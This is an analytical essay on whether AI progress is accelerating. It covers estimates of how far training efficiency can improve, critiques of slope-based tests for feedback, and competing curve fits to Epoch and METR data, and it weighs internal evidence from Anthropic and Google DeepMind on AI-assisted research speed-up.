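Training efficiency can't improve forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 how far away that limit is, using human learning as a reference point. A person's brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations while the person grows up and learns a profession. They assumed that the first AI system able to automate AI research would take 10²⁸ operations to train. Training would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning.

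Human learning is probably not as efficient as learning can be. People see little data, much of it of poor quality for the job they end up doing, and a brain cannot grow to suit a harder problem. Taking this into account, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the total room for improvement is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would reach that limit in 13 to 34 years.

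The assumption of 10²⁸ operations now looks high. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶. If a model of that size could automate AI research, developers would already have used two of the factors of ten by progressing faster than expected, and between 4 and 14 would remain.

The distance to the limit does not settle how long an acceleration could last, since the exponent may fall well before efficiency gets there. Take a feedback exponent of 1.2 and room for a millionfold gain, which is about 20 doublings. If progress slows only in proportion to the share of the maximum already reached, so that

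dA/dt ∝ A^1.2 · (1 − A/A_max)

the local exponent stays above one until efficiency reaches a sixth of its maximum, after 17 doublings. If the exponent instead falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, it drops below one after little more than three. Ord notes that an explosive equation may fit only a short period and still cover a very large range of capability. That is true of the 17 doublings but hardly of the three.

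Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgements about a burst of limited size. Nobody has measured how r changes as algorithms approach their limits. In the example, that change alone determines whether progress begins to slow after a tenfold gain or after a gain of more than 100,000-fold.

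## What the record of AI progress shows about acceleration

If AI progress already speeds up further progress, an analyst might be able to detect this from past capability scores without estimating every exponent separately. Jafari and colleagues propose a direct test. For each date, the analyst calculates the rate of improvement, dI/dt, and plots its logarithm against the logarithm of the capability level, I. If dI/dt = a · I^p, the points lie on a straight line with slope p. The analyst fits the line to a moving window of dates and concludes that p exceeds one if the estimated slope is more than about 1.6 standard errors above one.

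The available data are far too limited to estimate p reliably. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026, which gives 12 intervals. The index's rate of increase ranged from less than 2 points a year to 55, partly because companies release models at irregular times. A regression on these intervals gives a slope of about 0.1, with a standard error of about 7. Jafari and colleagues' sample-size formula implies that detecting a true p of 1.2 with 80% probability would take more than 80,000 observations this noisy. If capability is instead the exponential of the index, scaled to double every five points, about 200 observations would be enough.

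Jafari and colleagues also say that if the test fails to detect p > 1 and physical limits hold, the two together certify that no singularity will occur. With errors this large, the test would nearly always fail to detect p > 1, whatever the true value of p.

### Why the slope cannot identify feedback

More data would not solve the main problem. Suppose that capability grows according to

dI/dt = a(t) · I^p

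where a(t) stands for everything that affects progress from outside the feedback loop, such as investors' spending on compute. Taking logarithms and comparing how fast each side changes gives

measured slope = p + (growth rate of a) / (growth rate of I)

The test is valid only if the second term is zero, so outside inputs must stay constant. In practice they have grown enormously.

Without feedback, p is zero and dI/dt = C^α. If compute C grows at a steady rate g, the speed of progress grows at the rate αg. Capability eventually grows at αg too, because most of it comes from the latest and fastest additions. The measured slope is the ratio of these two growth rates, so it tends to one even though the true p is zero. If p is between zero and one, speed and capability both eventually grow at αg/(1−p), and the slope again tends to one.

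If spending accelerates, the slope exceeds one even without feedback. The table compares four systems that start at a capability of 1 and gain 0.5 a year at first. In the first two, α is 0.4.

| System | True p | Slope at start | Slope in year 2 | Slope in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 0 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Compute growth rises from fourfold a year to sixfold after one year and ninefold after two | 0 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
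| Outside inputs constant | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Outside support fades as e^(−0.2t) | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The second system would pass the test for a singular regime, even though its capability is finite at every date and has no effect on its own growth. The fourth would fail the test despite having the same feedback exponent as the third. The slope is above one exactly when the percentage growth rate of capability is rising.

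### What would separate the causes

The clearest test for self-sustaining acceleration would be to hold outside inputs fixed, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their definition of it. No leading company is likely to freeze its staff and chips to run this test, but a long chip shortage would be a rough substitute. If progress kept speeding up while compute barely grew, more compute could not be the explanation.

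Analysts can also measure the growth of inputs and subtract its effect, but this requires knowing α. In the second row of the table, compute contributes 1.31 to the slope in year two, and subtracting that leaves a feedback exponent of zero, which is correct. An analyst who believed α was 0.3 would subtract only 0.98 and report an exponent of 0.33. Analysts can't estimate α from the capability series if compute has always grown at the same rate, because its effect then looks like any other steady trend. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating each input's contribution separately and comparing the total with the rolling slope, but errors in α, β and γ would carry over into that comparison.

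Companies could measure the feedback directly with internal experiments. A company could give several teams the same research problem and compute, randomly assign them older or newer models, and record how much each team achieves. This would show how research progress depends on model capability when other inputs are equal. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three simpler kinds of data: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows internally, how research spending is divided between people, data and compute, and how much models contribute, for example the share of technical advances that AI produces.

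### A faster trend since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, although the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index.

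Since then, the top public scores have risen steadily. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models rises in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line on the index still means exponential growth in the time horizon, so progress is fast, but the public scores show no sign that the growth rate kept rising after the break.

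The time horizon trend is harder to interpret. Tadepalli puts the doubling time at four to seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a recent doubling time of 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, but notes that this pace may slow to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

The newest measurements cannot show which is right. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is 15 to 26 months of progress at doubling times of four to seven months. METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Its public chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

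Known spending trends do not explain the break in 2024. Genewein and colleagues describe growth in training compute as relatively steady for a decade. Investment by the large cloud companies is growing very fast, but one bank's forecast for 2027 implies that its percentage growth rate will not rise. Still, developers could speed up benchmark progress by moving a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning, even if total compute followed its old trend. Outsiders have very few figures on that share.

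### Curves fitted to the same progress

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) argued that the time horizon might soon level off. The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where absolute growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

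That comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, where the few longest ones dominate the error, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits optimise different things, and they evaluated both fits on the data used to produce them.

Later models have ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, and leading models had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so a curve with its inflection point then should level off near four hours. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above four hours, and METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

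Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies a base capability by a factor for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from older methods were slowing, and exponential growth will end unless another breakthrough follows. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and present their model to show how fragile the forecasts are.

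Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the alternatives more carefully by comparing eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It used four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted each curve only to the scores of models released before a cut-off date, then used the curve to predict the scores of later models, mainly over the following six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the test.

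| Measure | Best-performing description |
|---|---|
| Capabilities index | Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models |
| Logarithm of time horizon | Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models |
| Combined mathematics score | Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML | One straight line, no acceleration |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated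 concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest, and other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Both studies connect the recent gains with reasoning. They disagree about what comes next, because Ge and colleagues assume that reasoning has a ceiling, while Epoch AI's straight lines have none. Either description could hold even if AI has not sped up AI research, since people could have invented the new training methods and then spent a few years exploiting them.

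Fitting one curve through a single break of this sort can make it look like a singularity. Suppose five index points equal one doubling of the time horizon, and the index rises at 8 points a year for the two years before April 2024 and at 15 for the two years after. The horizon then grows exactly exponentially on each side of the break. Between the midpoints of the two periods, it doubles 4.6 times and its growth rate rises 1.9-fold. A power law through those midpoints has p = 1.2 and reaches infinity in the second half of 2027.

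### Evidence from inside the companies

Developers can see models that the public cannot, and they know their own inputs. Their accounts still differ, partly because they measured different things.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

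In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He gave no measured rate of progress, and his claim is compatible with a steady index. If ideas are getting harder to find, growing help from AI may already be keeping progress from slowing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measured coding activity. According to METR, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. Progress may not increase in proportion to code. If research output scales with the amount of code raised to the power of one third, eight times the code doubles output. With an exponent of one half, it multiplies output by 2.8.

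METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that the figure plausibly implies a speed-up of more than twofold for individual researchers, though others at METR disagree. In Kwa's favour, other work can't have completely held back coding. If people had spent half their time on coding and always needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code they could use. The argument is weakest on how valuable the extra code is. One reader replied that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

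METR's study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, comes closest to separating the causes, because it combined capability scores with information about inputs. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's estimated 1.9-fold speed-up means Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but growth in staff, experimental compute or spending on data could also raise the pace. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR allowed for these other inputs.

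The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. METR examined three, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

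Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, by 22.4 points a year, up to Claude Fable 5. Over the same two periods, growth in the best score from any company sped up only 1.2-fold. Anthropic had fallen about three points behind OpenAI by September 2025 and then overtook it, so some of its acceleration was catching up. The ratio of 1.7 also depends on the end point. It falls to 1.4 if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026 and scored slightly lower than Fable 5.

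Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If a 12-fold rise in productivity less than doubled the pace of progress, then either the employees overestimated the gain or something other than their labour now limits research. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

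The informal polls behind the 12-fold figure deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

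### Forecasts and what happened

Many forecasters expected less. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Todd also looked for indirect signs of acceleration. Compute prices might have been rising, which would make sense if algorithms were improving quickly relative to chip supply. AI revenue was accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

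According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt's whole range is below METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic. It is closer to the 1.2-fold change in the best public scores, though Greenblatt may have been estimating a different quantity.

Zvi puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superhuman AI, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if the pace keeps rising. But METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing the average rates before and after October 2025, and a single step up in speed would produce the same figure.
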